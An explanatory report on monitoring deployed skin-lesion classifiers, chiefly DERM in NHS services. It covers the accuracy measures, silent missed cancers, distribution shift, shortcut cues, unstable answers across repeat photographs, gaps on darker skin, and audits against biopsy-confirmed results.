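# Failure monitoring for deployed image classifiers that read skin lesions

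## Skin lesion classifiers in clinics and what counts as a failure

A skin lesion classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph of a mole, lump or patch of skin and returns a score for each diagnosis on a fixed list. Hospitals use these classifiers to identify which patients with suspected skin cancer need to see a specialist, and phone apps offer similar assessments to the public. Failure monitoring means finding a classifier's errors once it is in use and noticing when they become more frequent. This is difficult because confirmed diagnoses arrive late and only for some lesions. A biopsy can confirm what a suspicious lesion was, but doctors rarely biopsy lesions classified as benign, so missed cancers, the most harmful errors, are also the least likely to be discovered.

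UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year from general practitioners (GPs). About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS). Skin lesion classifiers are appealing because safely clearing even a third of the urgent referrals that aren't cancer would save dermatologists a lot of time.

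### One lesion's route through a clinic

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes how DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), a classifier from the London company Skin Analytics, fits into the service at two English hospital trusts. Skin Analytics staff co-wrote the paper.

Suppose a patient shows her GP a brown patch on her back. The GP refers her urgently to a photography hub, where a clinical photographer or healthcare assistant records her history and takes three kinds of smartphone picture: one to locate the patch on the body, one ordinary close-up, and one dermoscopic image, a magnified photograph taken through a dermatoscope, which is a lens with its own light. They also check that the lesion is suitable for DERM. DERM is not meant for patients under 18, lesions too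 large for the 15 mm lens, open ulcers, lesions under a nail or on the palms, soles or genitals, or lesions obscured by hair, a tattoo or a scar. Those cases go to a dermatologist without a score.

If the patch qualifies, its dermoscopic image goes into the network. DERM has seven possible labels: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, intraepidermal carcinoma (an early cancer confined to the top layer of skin, or Bowen's disease), actinic keratosis (a sun-damaged patch that can become cancer), atypical naevus (an irregular mole) and benign. It reports the most dangerous diagnosis whose threshold the image crosses, even if another diagnosis is more likely. For example, if the network gives the patch a score of 0.80 for seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless warty growth, and 0.12 for melanoma, and the melanoma threshold is 0.05 (all three numbers are invented), DERM reports melanoma.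 The patient stays on the urgent route, whereas a rule that reported the most likely diagnosis would send her home.

The makers set these thresholds to meet targets. Thomas and colleagues report that DERM had to catch at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, and at least 90% of basal cell carcinomas, intraepidermal carcinomas and actinic keratoses. One way to set a 95% threshold for melanoma is to rank 200 images of proven melanomas by melanoma score and place the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score, so that 190 images reach it and ten do not. A lower threshold would catch more melanomas but also send more patients with harmless moles to hospital. Because the targets allow some misses, a monitoring team has to tell those expected misses from new ones.

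Under this rule, a wrong diagnosis can still lead to the right action. Thomas and colleagues found two basal cell carcinomas that DERM had labelled as Bowen's disease, but both patients still reached a dermatologist. The critical error is a cancer that crosses no threshold, because DERM then labels it benign. Even then, the patient may not be sent home, because patients can have up to three lesions photographed and are eligible for discharge only if DERM labels them all benign.

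If the system labels a lesion benign, the service discharges the patient from the urgent route with advice on what to watch for. Some hospitals have a dermatologist check benign labels before discharge, a step known as a second read. At the two trusts, a consultant did this within 48 hours for every patient DERM had marked for discharge. Without a second read, the system is running autonomously. An NHS dermatologist reviews every case with a label other than benign, whether or not the hospital uses second reads.

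### The basic measures, on 1,000 lesions

A hypothetical classifier reads 1,000 lesions and either flags each one for a specialist or clears it. Of these lesions, 6% are cancers, which is NICE's figure for urgent referrals. For simplicity, the rest are all harmless.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Harmless | 282 | 658 | 940 |
| Total | 339 | 661 | 1,000 |

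Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the classifier flags, here 57 of 60, or 95%. Specificity is the share of harmless lesions that it clears, here 658 of 940, or 70%. Both measures group lesions by their true diagnosis, which nobody knows while the patient is in the room. Predictive values group lesions by the classifier's output instead. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged lesions that are cancer, here 57 of 339, or 17%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared lesions that are harmless, here 658 of 661, or 99.5%.

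When cancer is rare, negative predictive value can stay high even if a classifier misses many cancers. A rule that cleared all 1,000 lesions without examining them would score 94%. If the hypothetical classifier's sensitivity fell from 95% to 80%, missed cancers would rise from three to 12, but its negative predictive value would fall only from 99.5% to 98.2%. Skin Analytics (2026) claims in its publicity that DERM "correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". If that is a negative predictive value, as the wording suggests, the hypothetical classifier matches it at 95% sensitivity, while missing one cancer in twenty. The value is higher still for a single, rarer cancer. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *Chelsea and Westminster Hospital leads the way with autonomous AI technology* gives 99.96% for ruling out melanoma. Both figures may be correct, but a team that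 monitored only negative predictive value would see little change as missed cancers increased.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank lesions, regardless of the threshold, so a high AUROC does not guarantee that the threshold is sensible. It is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example there are 60 × 940 = 56,400 such pairs. In 57 × 658 = 37,506 of them, the classifier flagged the cancer and cleared the harmless lesion, so the cancer has the higher score. In 3 × 282 = 846 pairs, the order is reversed. The order of the remaining pairs depends on scores that are not in the table, so the table is compatible with any AUROC from 0.665 to 0.985.

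### Silent failures and worsening systems

The 282 false alarms in the table cost money, take time and cause worry, but a dermatologist looks at each one and corrects it. No one is scheduled to review the three missed cancers unless the hospital runs a second read. Some of them may also be easier to find than others. If one melanoma scored 0.049 against a threshold of 0.05, a team that reviewed borderline cases would find it. If another scored 0.001, its score would look like those of the 658 harmless lesions below the threshold. A wrong answer like this, with no sign that it is wrong, is called a silent failure.

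Monitoring has to detect both individual wrong answers and a decline in the system as a whole, and a check that does one may be useless for the other. To catch individual errors, the team must find the three missed cancers among the 661 lesions the classifier called benign, preferably before the patients go home. A team can detect a decline without identifying any misdiagnosed patients. For example, a sudden change in the average brightness of the week's images may reveal a faulty lens, but it doesn't show which patient has a melanoma. Confirming a decline also takes time. With 60 cancers and a true sensitivity of 95%, chance alone will produce six or more misses about 8% of the time, so a rise from three to six in one batch of 1,000 is weak evidence of decline.

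NICE notes that DERM's algorithm is fixed and does not update itself. A given version should return the same scores for the same image next year as it does today. If DERM's accuracy changes, either the makers have released a new version, as they did at the two trusts in April 2022, or the images and patients have changed. A difference between the data a classifier receives in use and its training data is called distribution shift, and it comes in three kinds.

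A shift in the images changes how a lesion looks without any change in the disease. During a routine audit at the two trusts, Thomas and colleagues found that staff had photographed a small number of lesions with an unapproved dermatoscope that lacked polarised light. Polarisation cuts glare from the skin's surface, so the same melanoma can look different without it, and the classifier's score may fall below a threshold it would otherwise have crossed.

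A shift in how common each disease is can change how likely the classifier's answers are to be correct, even if the network behaves the same way. If the cancers in the table double to 120 while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the classifier misses six, its negative predictive value falls to 99.0%, and 30% of its flags are cancers. If the cancers fall to 20, it misses one, but only 6% of its flags are cancers. In practice, prevalence rarely changes alone, since a service that sees more cancers may also see them at an earlier or later stage, which changes sensitivity too.

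The last kind is a shift in the diseases present. A network with seven labels cannot report an eighth disease, so it must spread its scores over the labels it has. The thresholds often still send such a lesion to the right place. Thomas and colleagues counted 16 rare skin cancers among the lesions that the earlier DERM version assessed. It labelled 13 of them melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, so they were sent to the right place despite the wrong diagnosis. It labelled the other three benign. One was a marginal zone lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system that had produced visible changes in the skin. The other two were deposits of melanoma under skin that looked normal, and reviewers judged that those two should not have gone through the service.

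### What is in use in December 2026

NICE recommended DERM for NHS use in May 2025 on condition that the company gathers more evidence over three years. It reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendation unchanged. Under NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, patients give informed consent, and a hospital new to DERM should consider starting with a second read. The hospital can move to autonomous use once it has confidence in its own practice. For patients with black or brown skin, the second read should continue throughout the three years because these groups make up few of the cases so far. More than 650,000 people entered the urgent skin cancer route in 2023/24, and NHS England thinks DERM could discharge around 30% of cases.

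The largest expansion so far began this October, when Skin Analytics announced that DERM would go live in all 18 NHS trusts in South East England, extending it to a further 9 million people. The company says DERM has already been used in 25 trusts and for more than 250,000 patients, with more than 25,000 cancers confirmed under the microscope. That is roughly one cancer for every ten patients, compared with the 6% that NICE gives for urgent referrals generally. The company does not explain the gap, which may come from the hospitals it serves or from counting several cancers in one patient.

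Autonomous discharge is already routine in some places. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports on a study, presented by Lucy Thomas and colleagues at a European dermatology congress, of 8,391 patients who went through an autonomous pathway at two hospital sites. The software first confirmed that the image was dermoscopic and of adequate quality, then applied labels in order of risk. It marked 37% of patients for discharge at one site and 32% at the other. After exclusions, 31% and 25% were discharged without a clinician's review. The team found few missed cancers and no harm "within available follow-up", but a missed melanoma can take a long time to become apparent.

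Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *REAL-DERM* describes an independent study, commissioned by NHS England, that will compare pathways with and without DERM in at least 200,000 adults, half on each. The study is still being set up, so the South East is adopting DERM before the results are available.

In June, Skin Analytics (2026) launched DERM Zero, a version of DERM that needs no dermatoscope. It reads an ordinary close-up taken on any of 33 phone models and returns either "no further action needed" or a referral. It has a European certificate in class III, the highest-risk category of medical device, and the company wants healthcare providers to offer it in GP surgeries and pharmacies. The launch announcement cites a 98% cancer detection rate from the company's own surveillance of DERM, but that rate comes from dermoscopic images of patients whose lesions a GP had already found suspicious.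 In pharmacies, DERM Zero would read plain phone photographs of people whom no GP had selected, so it needs its own performance data.

Consumer apps are more numerous and far less supervised. In a 2024 search, a European task force found 1,746 dermatology apps of all kinds and selected 420 for review. It concluded that most lack strong clinical validation, according to Dermatology Times. Some apps are better established than others. Dutch health insurers, for example, have reimbursed SkinVision, which rates a photographed lesion as low, medium or high risk, according to MDedge's *AI skin cancer apps do they work*.

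The newest test of such apps appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 1 December 2026. According to International Business Times Australia's *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test*, Elizabeth Zhang, Murad Alam and colleagues at Northwestern University searched Apple's and Google's app stores for skin cancer terms and found 16 eligible apps, six of which had disappeared by April 2026. They tested the remaining ten on two clinical photographs of one lesion from each of 193 patients. Biopsy had shown 110 of the lesions to be benign and 83 to be cancerous or precancerous, including 20 melanomas. The researchers required at least 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a standard they set themselves rather than taking from a regulator.

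No app met both the sensitivity and specificity targets. HealthDay's *Mobile Apps Rarely Meet Thresholds for Identifying Skin Lesions* (2026) gives sensitivities from 42.2% to 96.4% and specificities from 0% to 80%. Two apps met the sensitivity target and one met the specificity target. For melanoma alone, sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100%. One app missed all 20 melanomas, and two caught all 20 but had specificities of only 13.9% and 14.5%. Those two apps correctly identified 24 and 25 of the 173 lesions that were not melanoma and flagged the rest. The sample of 20 melanomas is also small enough that an app with a true sensitivity of 86% would catch all of them about one time in twenty.

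In Infobae's *10 apps de IA fueron probadas para detectar cáncer de piel* (2026), Alam worries most that an app will confidently label a melanoma harmless. This failure is silent, with no second read to catch it and no hospital counting such errors.

It is uncertain how well the figures apply to home use. Trained clinic staff took the photographs, probably in better conditions than users have at home, and the sample included few patients with darker skin. However, every benign lesion in the test had looked suspicious enough to biopsy, and ordinary moles may be easier to identify as benign. The test did not include SkinVision, as Berliner Zeitung's *App statt Arzt?* (2026) points out, citing the *Washington Post*. The developers of three tested apps told the *Post* that their products were never meant to diagnose skin cancer.

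## The errors to look for

Classifiers miss some skin cancers that look so much like harmless moles that dermatologists miss them too. Other errors have causes that a monitoring team can look for. The lesion may be a disease that was missing from the training data, or the photographer may have used a different camera or stood further away than in the training photos. The network may have learned to rely on ink marks or rulers in the photos. It may also give a different answer when someone photographs the same lesion again, or do worse on dark skin.

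Most of the well-known experiments on these errors date from before 2025. Better networks have since replaced the ones tested, but the experiments still show how each error arises. In tests from 2025 and 2026, newer networks were more accurate overall but still made several of the same mistakes.

### Diseases missing from the training data

When a lesion's true diagnosis isn't on a classifier's list, the wrong label can still come with high confidence. The reason is softmax, the calculation at the end of most such classifiers, which turns the network's raw score for each diagnosis into a probability. If z_i is the raw score for diagnosis i, its probability is

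p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The denominator sums over every diagnosis on the list, so their probabilities always add up to 1, leaving no probability for "none of these".

Suppose a network is trained to recognise only basal cell carcinoma, melanoma and moles. A typical basal cell carcinoma gets raw scores of 9, 5 and 4, which softmax converts to a 97.6% probability of basal cell carcinoma. A scar, which resembles none of the three, gets raw scores of 1, −3 and −4. Its probability of being basal cell carcinoma is also 97.6%, because softmax depends only on the gaps between the raw scores, not on how high they are. This error sends the patient to hospital unnecessarily. A rare cancer that looked most like a mole could get an equally high probability of being a mole, and the patient would be wrongly cleared.

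The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which keeps a public archive of skin images, tested this in a 2019 competition. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) describes the design and results. The organisers gave teams 25,331 dermoscopic training images from Vienna and Barcelona, covering eight diagnoses. The 8,238 test images also included scars, eczema, psoriasis, infections and other conditions outside those eight. Teams had to put images of these other conditions in a ninth category, for which the organisers supplied no examples.

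The 25 best algorithms recognised 11% of the unfamiliar conditions on average, about the same as guessing among nine categories. They labelled 47% as cancers, most often basal cell carcinoma, probably because scars and inflamed skin are pink, like most basal cell carcinomas. The best team had trained a model on its own extra pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts, yet the top algorithm recognised only 1.6% of the unfamiliar images. Expert dermatologists also found the task hard, recognising 26% of these conditions on a shared subset where the algorithms recognised 6%.

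Most of the unfamiliar conditions were benign, so the usual harm would have been a needless biopsy. Missing a rare cancer is more dangerous. Medical Xpress' *Skin cancer app fails to identify rare, aggressive cancers* (2021) describes a test by Lloyd Steele and colleagues at the University of London of a consumer app certified in Europe as a medical device. Their images included 28 Merkel cell carcinomas, a rare and fast-growing skin cancer, and 35 amelanotic melanomas, which lack the usual brown pigment, as well as benign lesions such as 28 seborrhoeic keratoses. The researchers concluded that the app may not adequately recognise these cancers. With only 28 Merkel cell carcinomas, each miss changes the measured sensitivity by almost four percentage points, so the test can reveal a problem but only roughly estimate its size.

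Amelanotic melanoma is an unusual form of a disease on the classifier's list of diagnoses. Combalia and colleagues found that the 25 best algorithms correctly identified 71% of pigmented melanomas but only 46% of those without pigment. However, the algorithms labelled 27% of the unpigmented melanomas as basal cell carcinoma, which would also have sent the patient to a specialist. Adding up the benign labels in the researchers' breakdown shows that the algorithms classified about 11% of unpigmented melanomas and 20% of pigmented ones as benign. A service that refers every suspected cancer would therefore have missed a larger share of the pigmented melanomas.

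A network's confidence often does not indicate that a disease was missing from its training data. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained networks on only melanomas and moles, then tested them on 132 actinic keratoses and 1,518 seborrhoeic keratoses. Their main network was less confident about these lesions than about moles, but no less confident than about melanomas. A rule that sent low-confidence images to a dermatologist would therefore have to send many melanomas as well to catch many of these lesions.

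Missing labels are only part of the problem. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, just before its final layer, and training on a few cancers may produce features that carry little information about anything else. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) removed the final layer from four networks and trained a small new classifier, called a probe, on each network's features. The probe learns the new labels, so missing labels cannot explain a poor result.

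A network trained on skin cancer images had a balanced accuracy (the average share of correct answers across categories) of 0.62 on familiar diagnoses. This fell to 0.21 on seven broad categories dominated by unfamiliar conditions such as eczema and infections, where guessing would score 0.14. DermLIP, a network trained on a wide range of dermatology images and text, fell only from 0.52 to 0.36. The cancer network also did little better than chance on the unfamiliar conditions in a test that checked whether images of the same condition had similar features, without training a probe. The change of camera probably explains some of the fall, because the familiar images were dermoscopic and patients took the unfamiliar ones themselves.

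Newer networks have narrowed the gap with specialists. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (2026), a study led by Julien Anriot and Luc Thomas in Lyon, compared three systems with 652 physicians on 1,117 cases, including rare and atypical tumours. An older network chose the right diagnosis 56.7% of the time. PanDerm, a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks), reached 72.2% from images alone, close to the 74.2% of physicians with more than ten years' experience.

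PanDerm still missed many cancers. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that PanDerm correctly identified 94% of benign lesions and had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 for telling benign from malignant. Balanced accuracy here is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so PanDerm detected about 70% of malignant lesions. The missed cancers seemed to be disproportionately on the hands and feet, perhaps because public training data contain few melanomas from those sites. DERM's exclusion of palms, soles and nails guards against this error if staff apply it.

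### Changes of camera, distance and clinic

A network that recognises a disease well in one kind of picture can still miss it in another. The simplest example is a change in the camera's distance from the skin. Kunwor and colleagues resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size. If such a picture covers 30 mm of skin, a 6 mm mole is 45 pixels wide. If the photographer moves back until the picture covers 60 mm, the mole is 22 pixels wide and has a quarter of the area, and fine details that distinguish a melanoma may disappear. Lighting and lenses also alter the picture by changing its colour, glare and sharpness.

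The clearest test uses several pictures of the same lesion. Staff at Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic photographed 1,290 lesions from 796 patients for *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking* (Chiou, Omiye and colleagues, posted June 2024). They photographed each lesion from 30 cm and 15 cm with an Apple phone or tablet, and again through a dermatoscope. The main analysis used the 1,046 lesions with a biopsy result. Since the lesions were the same at each distance, any large difference in accuracy had to come from the pictures.

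DeepDerm, one of the four networks tested, had trained on both ordinary and dermoscopic images. It detected 17% of the malignant lesions in photographs taken from 30 cm, 30% in those taken from 15 cm and 37% in images taken through a dermatoscope. ModelDerm, which had trained only on ordinary photographs, did worse on dermoscopic images than on ordinary ones. A classifier therefore works best on the kind of image it trained on, and a hospital that buys better equipment could get worse results.

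All four networks did worse on at least one measure than in their original publications. ModelDerm's sensitivity fell from 62.7% to 46.8% and its specificity from 90.0% to 79.0%. ADAE, a melanoma detector, kept its sensitivity of 97% but ruled out melanoma in only 13% of the lesions that weren't melanoma. Its makers had designed it for lesions that a doctor already suspected of being melanoma, and MIDAS contained many other kinds. A team that tracked only ADAE's sensitivity would have missed these false alarms. Using several classifiers would not have prevented every error, because all four networks misclassified every tested image of 27 lesions. The dermatologists' first diagnosis was right for about half of those lesions.

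Clinics also differ in the lesions they see and how carefully they select their images. In the ISIC competition, the best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on images from Vienna and 58.8% on images from Barcelona. Both hospitals had supplied training images, so an unfamiliar hospital does not explain the fall. Barcelona's test images were more like everyday practice, with more varied quality and some unfamiliar diseases. Most of the fall came from harder images of known diseases, since the median result across all entries was 68% for Vienna, 49% for Barcelona without the unfamiliar diseases, and 42% with them.

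Newer evidence supports both explanations. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) tested a telemedicine model in a new setting, on photographs taken by patients and by clinicians. According to the summary in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026), the mix of diseases caused more of the errors than image quality did. In the Lyon study, by contrast, PanDerm's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 66.3% when it was given clinical photographs and patient details as well as the original images. The investigators, quoted by McNulty, said this was likely because PanDerm had trained on close-ups, while the test photographs were more distant and cluttered.

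Camera distance matters for products such as DERM Zero that read plain phone photographs. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) reviewed 18 studies and found the lowest accuracy in smartphone settings. Software can reject a blurred or dark photograph, but a sharp one taken from 30 cm may pass every quality check and still be too distant for the network.

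### Ink, rulers and other shortcuts

Training reinforces a network's use of any cue that helps it predict the label, including shortcuts, which are cues that correlate with the diagnosis in the training data but are not signs of disease. Surgical ink is a likely shortcut because doctors often draw on the skin around lesions they plan to remove.

Suppose a training set has 100 melanomas and 900 moles, and 60 of the melanomas and 90 of the moles have ink beside them. Melanomas then make up 40% of the 150 inked lesions but less than 5% of the other 850. A network can reduce its training errors by raising the melanoma score whenever it detects ink, even if it learns nothing about the lesion. It will then raise false alarms in a clinic that marks every lesion, and it may score melanomas too low in a clinic that never uses ink, where the pictures will contain nothing unusual. Rulers could have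 the same effect if doctors mostly measure lesions that worry them, and plasters could have the opposite effect if they appear mainly in training pictures of harmless moles.

Young and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Winkler and colleagues as evidence that surgical ink can reduce a network's specificity for melanoma. Medical students recorded which ISIC images contained pen marks, and Combalia and colleagues compared how the 25 best algorithms performed on images with and without them. With ink, the share of moles labelled as melanoma rose slightly, from 7.6% to 9.8%, but the share of melanomas correctly identified fell from 71% to 53%, and the share of melanomas labelled as moles rose from 13% to 23%. If the algorithms had simply treated ink as a sign of melanoma, they would have identified more of the inked melanomas.

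Lesions with ink beside them may have differed from unmarked ones in other ways, such as size, type or hospital, so this comparison cannot show that ink caused the errors. A direct test changes only the mark, for instance by photographing the same lesion before and after someone draws beside it.

A shortcut can also be invisible to people. The ISIC test set included a group of Vienna images whose source was labelled "MoleMax". The 25 best algorithms correctly identified 99% of the moles in this group but labelled every melanoma a mole. Combalia and colleagues think the different proportions of moles and melanomas in each source probably explain the result. If nearly all the training images from one source are moles, a network can learn to label pictures with that source's colours and sharpness as moles. Because all 25 algorithms missed every melanoma in the group, it probably contained very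 few, so it is weak evidence for any general error rate.

The competition algorithms date from 2019, and a newer network may have learned different shortcuts from different data. Each classifier needs its own test.

### Different answers for the same lesion

A classifier sometimes gets one photograph of a lesion right and another photograph of the same lesion wrong. Young and colleagues studied this with networks that matched dermatologists at telling melanomas from moles. Their most realistic test images came from patients referred for remote review at a US veterans' hospital. Staff had photographed 79 of the lesions more than once at the same visit. For 24 of these (30%), the main network's scores fell on both sides of the threshold for suspecting melanoma.

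The researchers also rotated and flipped single images and adjusted their brightness and contrast. Across the test sets, these changes produced at least one wrong answer for 6.5% to 22% of lesions. Most changes in score were small, with a median of 1.4 percentage points, but a small change can change the decision when the score is near a threshold. At the hospital's threshold of 20.9%, a lesion that scored 20.2% before rotation and 21.6% afterwards would change from cleared to flagged.

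This instability surprised the researchers because the networks had seen rotated and brightened images in training. They suggest that training can include only a sample of the endless possible changes. Averaging a network's answers over several altered copies of an image did not improve its AUROC. The digital changes also understated the problem in the veterans' hospital images. They altered the decision for 16% of lesions, about half the rate for repeat photographs, which can differ in angle, focus, distance and lighting all at once.

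Newer networks have the same weakness. In *Picking the Right Image to Classify*, Gröger, Weishaupt and colleagues (2026) tested nine networks, including PanDerm, on six collections with several images per case. The networks gave two images from the same case different diagnoses 34% to 69% of the time, and 50% on average. These figures are not directly comparable with the 30% in the earlier study, because in two of the collections the images of a "case" could show different parts of one patient's body. Some tasks also had as many as 20 diagnoses, which gives more room for disagreement. The researchers used general-purpose features with a simple classifier on top, and a finished medical product might be more stable.

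Two of the collections contain true repeat photographs. One has 1,956 lesions with two to six dermoscopic images each, and the other has 512 lesions with repeat smartphone photographs. On average, the networks classified some images correctly and others wrongly for 31% of the lesions in the first collection. Always choosing a correctly classified image when one existed would have raised weighted F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by 14.5 points for the dermoscopic images and 21.7 for the smartphone ones.

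A network can classify one photograph of a lesion correctly and another incorrectly, and always using the same viewpoint would not solve this. In a collection with a close-up, an angled view and a distant view of each lesion, the correctly classified images were spread almost evenly across the three views. Software that searches for unusual images does not flag these photographs either. A clinic can detect this instability by taking a second photograph and referring the case to a dermatologist if the two results disagree, but it will still miss a cancer that the network classifies as benign in both.

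### Performance on dark skin

Researchers usually group skin tones with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, skin that burns very easily, to type VI, deeply pigmented skin that rarely burns. Public training collections contain mostly images of light skin. A brown lesion may contrast less with darker skin, and a network trained on few such images may misclassify it.

The best-known early test used Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and similar numbers of light, medium and dark skin tones. Chiou and colleagues report that their group had found classifiers performed markedly worse on these images, especially for Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, summarises the same work and notes that further training on diverse images reduced the gap.

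More recent results differ on how large the gap is. Tjiu and Lu found a pooled AUROC 0.07 lower on darker skin. If AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.83, for example, the classifier would rank a cancer below a harmless lesion in 17 of every 100 pairs instead of 10. *DermINO* (2025), which introduces a foundation model for dermatology, reports stable accuracy from type I to type VI, but this result comes from the model's developers and needs independent confirmation. On the MIDAS images, ModelDerm was 78% accurate for types III to VI and 59% accurate for types I and II. Much of its training data came from South Korea, which may explain the difference. But the difference nearly disappeared on F1, a measure less affected by the proportion of cancers in each group, and only 17% of the patients had types III to VI.

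Kunwor and colleagues argue that the field has paid too much attention to skin tone and too little to disease. In their tests, balanced accuracy differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst skin tone groups, much less than it fell on unfamiliar diseases. The cancer-trained network did worst on the lightest skin, and a general-purpose network did worst on the darkest.

The evidence is too weak to rule out skin tone as a cause of errors. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and the gap for the cancer-trained network could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.03 to 0.28. Some gap between the best and worst groups' scores would also appear by chance, even if the network performed equally well on every group. Skin tone and the kind of lesion could both explain an error on the same patient, since people with darker skin may come to the clinic with a different mix of diseases and may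 have melanomas on the palms or soles more often.

Overall accuracy will not reveal this error when few patients have dark skin. If a classifier misses one in five cancers in patients with black skin, a hospital that sees ten of these cancers in a year has an 11% chance of seeing no misses. NHS England requires second reads to continue for patients with black or brown skin, which allows hospitals to find misses while they accumulate cases.

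### Errors, signs and checks

| Error | Visible sign | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Disease missing from the training data | Often none, because the classifier gives a familiar label with high confidence | A second read, or a measure of how unusual the image's features are |
| Different camera, distance or clinic | Blur, glare or a small lesion in the frame, but sometimes none | Image checks before scoring, and comparison of recent images with earlier ones |
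| Shortcut | Ink, a ruler or a plaster, but none if the cue is the look of a particular camera | Pictures of the same lesion with and without the mark, and separate sensitivity for each image source |
| Unstable answer | None in a single photograph | A second photograph, or rotated and brightened copies of the first |
| Weaker performance on dark skin | None in overall accuracy | Sensitivity by skin tone from confirmed diagnoses, with second reads while numbers are small |

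## Measuring errors from confirmed diagnoses

The direct way to measure a classifier's errors is to compare its labels with the lesions' confirmed diagnoses. A hospital has to arrange this before launch, or many of the diagnoses will never reach the people counting the errors. Even then, the count leaves out some missed cancers, and a single hospital sees so few melanomas that it can take more than a year to confirm a serious decline in the classifier's performance.

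### What to arrange before launch

The hospital and the maker first need to agree on what counts as an error. Because a wrong label can still send a patient to a dermatologist, Thomas and colleagues scored DERM separately on whether it labelled melanomas as melanoma, whether it gave skin cancers any of its three main cancer labels, and whether it referred every lesion that needed a specialist, including precancers and atypical moles.

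Whether a product meets its target can depend on what counts as a detected melanoma. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by the consultancy Edge Health, covers 33,693 lesions that DERM assessed between April 2022 and January 2024. DERM labelled 776 of the 835 melanomas as melanoma, or 92.9%, which is below its makers' 95% target. It sent another 19 to a dermatologist under a different label, and counting those as successes raises the figure to 95.2%.

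The maker also needs the biopsy results, which the hospital holds. According to NICE, DERM costs £30 per referral, plus £8.20 if NHS staff review the case, and this total falls by only £2.30, to £35.90, if the hospital shares its biopsy results. Hospitals also have no duty to help. Skin Analytics tells them in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* that NICE's demand for more evidence applies only to the company.

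Second reads need a stopping rule. Thomas and colleagues suggest continuing them until the classifier has met its sensitivity target for at least six months at two or more sites.

Some missed cancers are discovered only when the patient returns with the same lesion, so someone has to search for these return visits. Thomas and colleagues counted a cancer as missed if the patient returned within six months of discharge, which may be too short a period. NHS England's white paper found 24 lesions for which the patient returned after being discharged by a dermatologist, on average 16 months later. Eleven were cancers, including one melanoma. Some may have become cancerous between visits, since seven of the 24 had a benign biopsy the first time and a suspicious one the second.

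NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) suggests the national cancer registry as a further source. A registry can also include patients who go to a different hospital the second time.

Finally, the hospital should record its biopsy and discharge rates before it starts using the classifier. The two hospitals that Thomas and colleagues studied lacked good earlier figures, so the researchers couldn't tell how DERM had changed either rate.

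### DERM's results at two hospitals

Between July 2021 and October 2022, the DERM software assessed 10,925 patients at hospital trusts in Birmingham and West Suffolk. Version B replaced version A in April 2022. Thomas and colleagues analysed 8,571 of the patients' lesions, all with a final diagnosis and the patient's consent to research. They required a biopsy to confirm a cancer, but accepted a dermatologist's opinion that a lesion was harmless.

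The brackets below hold 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how far chance could have moved each figure.

| | Version A, Birmingham | Version A, West Suffolk | Version B, Birmingham | Version B, West Suffolk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas labelled melanoma | 133 of 140: 95.0% (90.0–97.6) | 32 of 33: 97.0% (84.7–99.5) | 58 of 58: 100% (93.8–100) | 18 of 18: 100% (82.4–100) |
| Skin cancers given a main cancer label | 722 of 752: 96.0% (94.4–97.2) | 149 of 150: 99.3% (96.3–99.9) | 178 of 180: 98.9% (96.0–99.7) | 68 of 68: 100% (94.7–100) |
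| Cancers, precancers and atypical moles sent on | 1,667 of 1,784: 93.4% (92.2–94.5) | 316 of 333: 94.9% (92.0–96.8) | 673 of 770: 87.4% (84.9–89.6) | 222 of 248: 89.5% (85.1–92.7) |
| Harmless lesions labelled benign | 1,408 of 2,851: 49.4% (47.6–51.2) | 153 of 376: 40.7% (35.8–45.7) | 1,333 of 1,815: 73.4% (71.4–75.4) | 276 of 394: 70.1% (65.4–74.4) |

Version B cleared many more harmless lesions, and the difference is far too large to be chance. It may also have been better at finding melanoma, but that is less certain. Version A failed to label eight of 173 melanomas correctly, and version B labelled all 76 correctly. If the two were equally sensitive, all eight errors would still fall on version A by chance about one time in 20. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 95% would also have about a 5% chance of detecting all 58 of Birmingham's melanomas.

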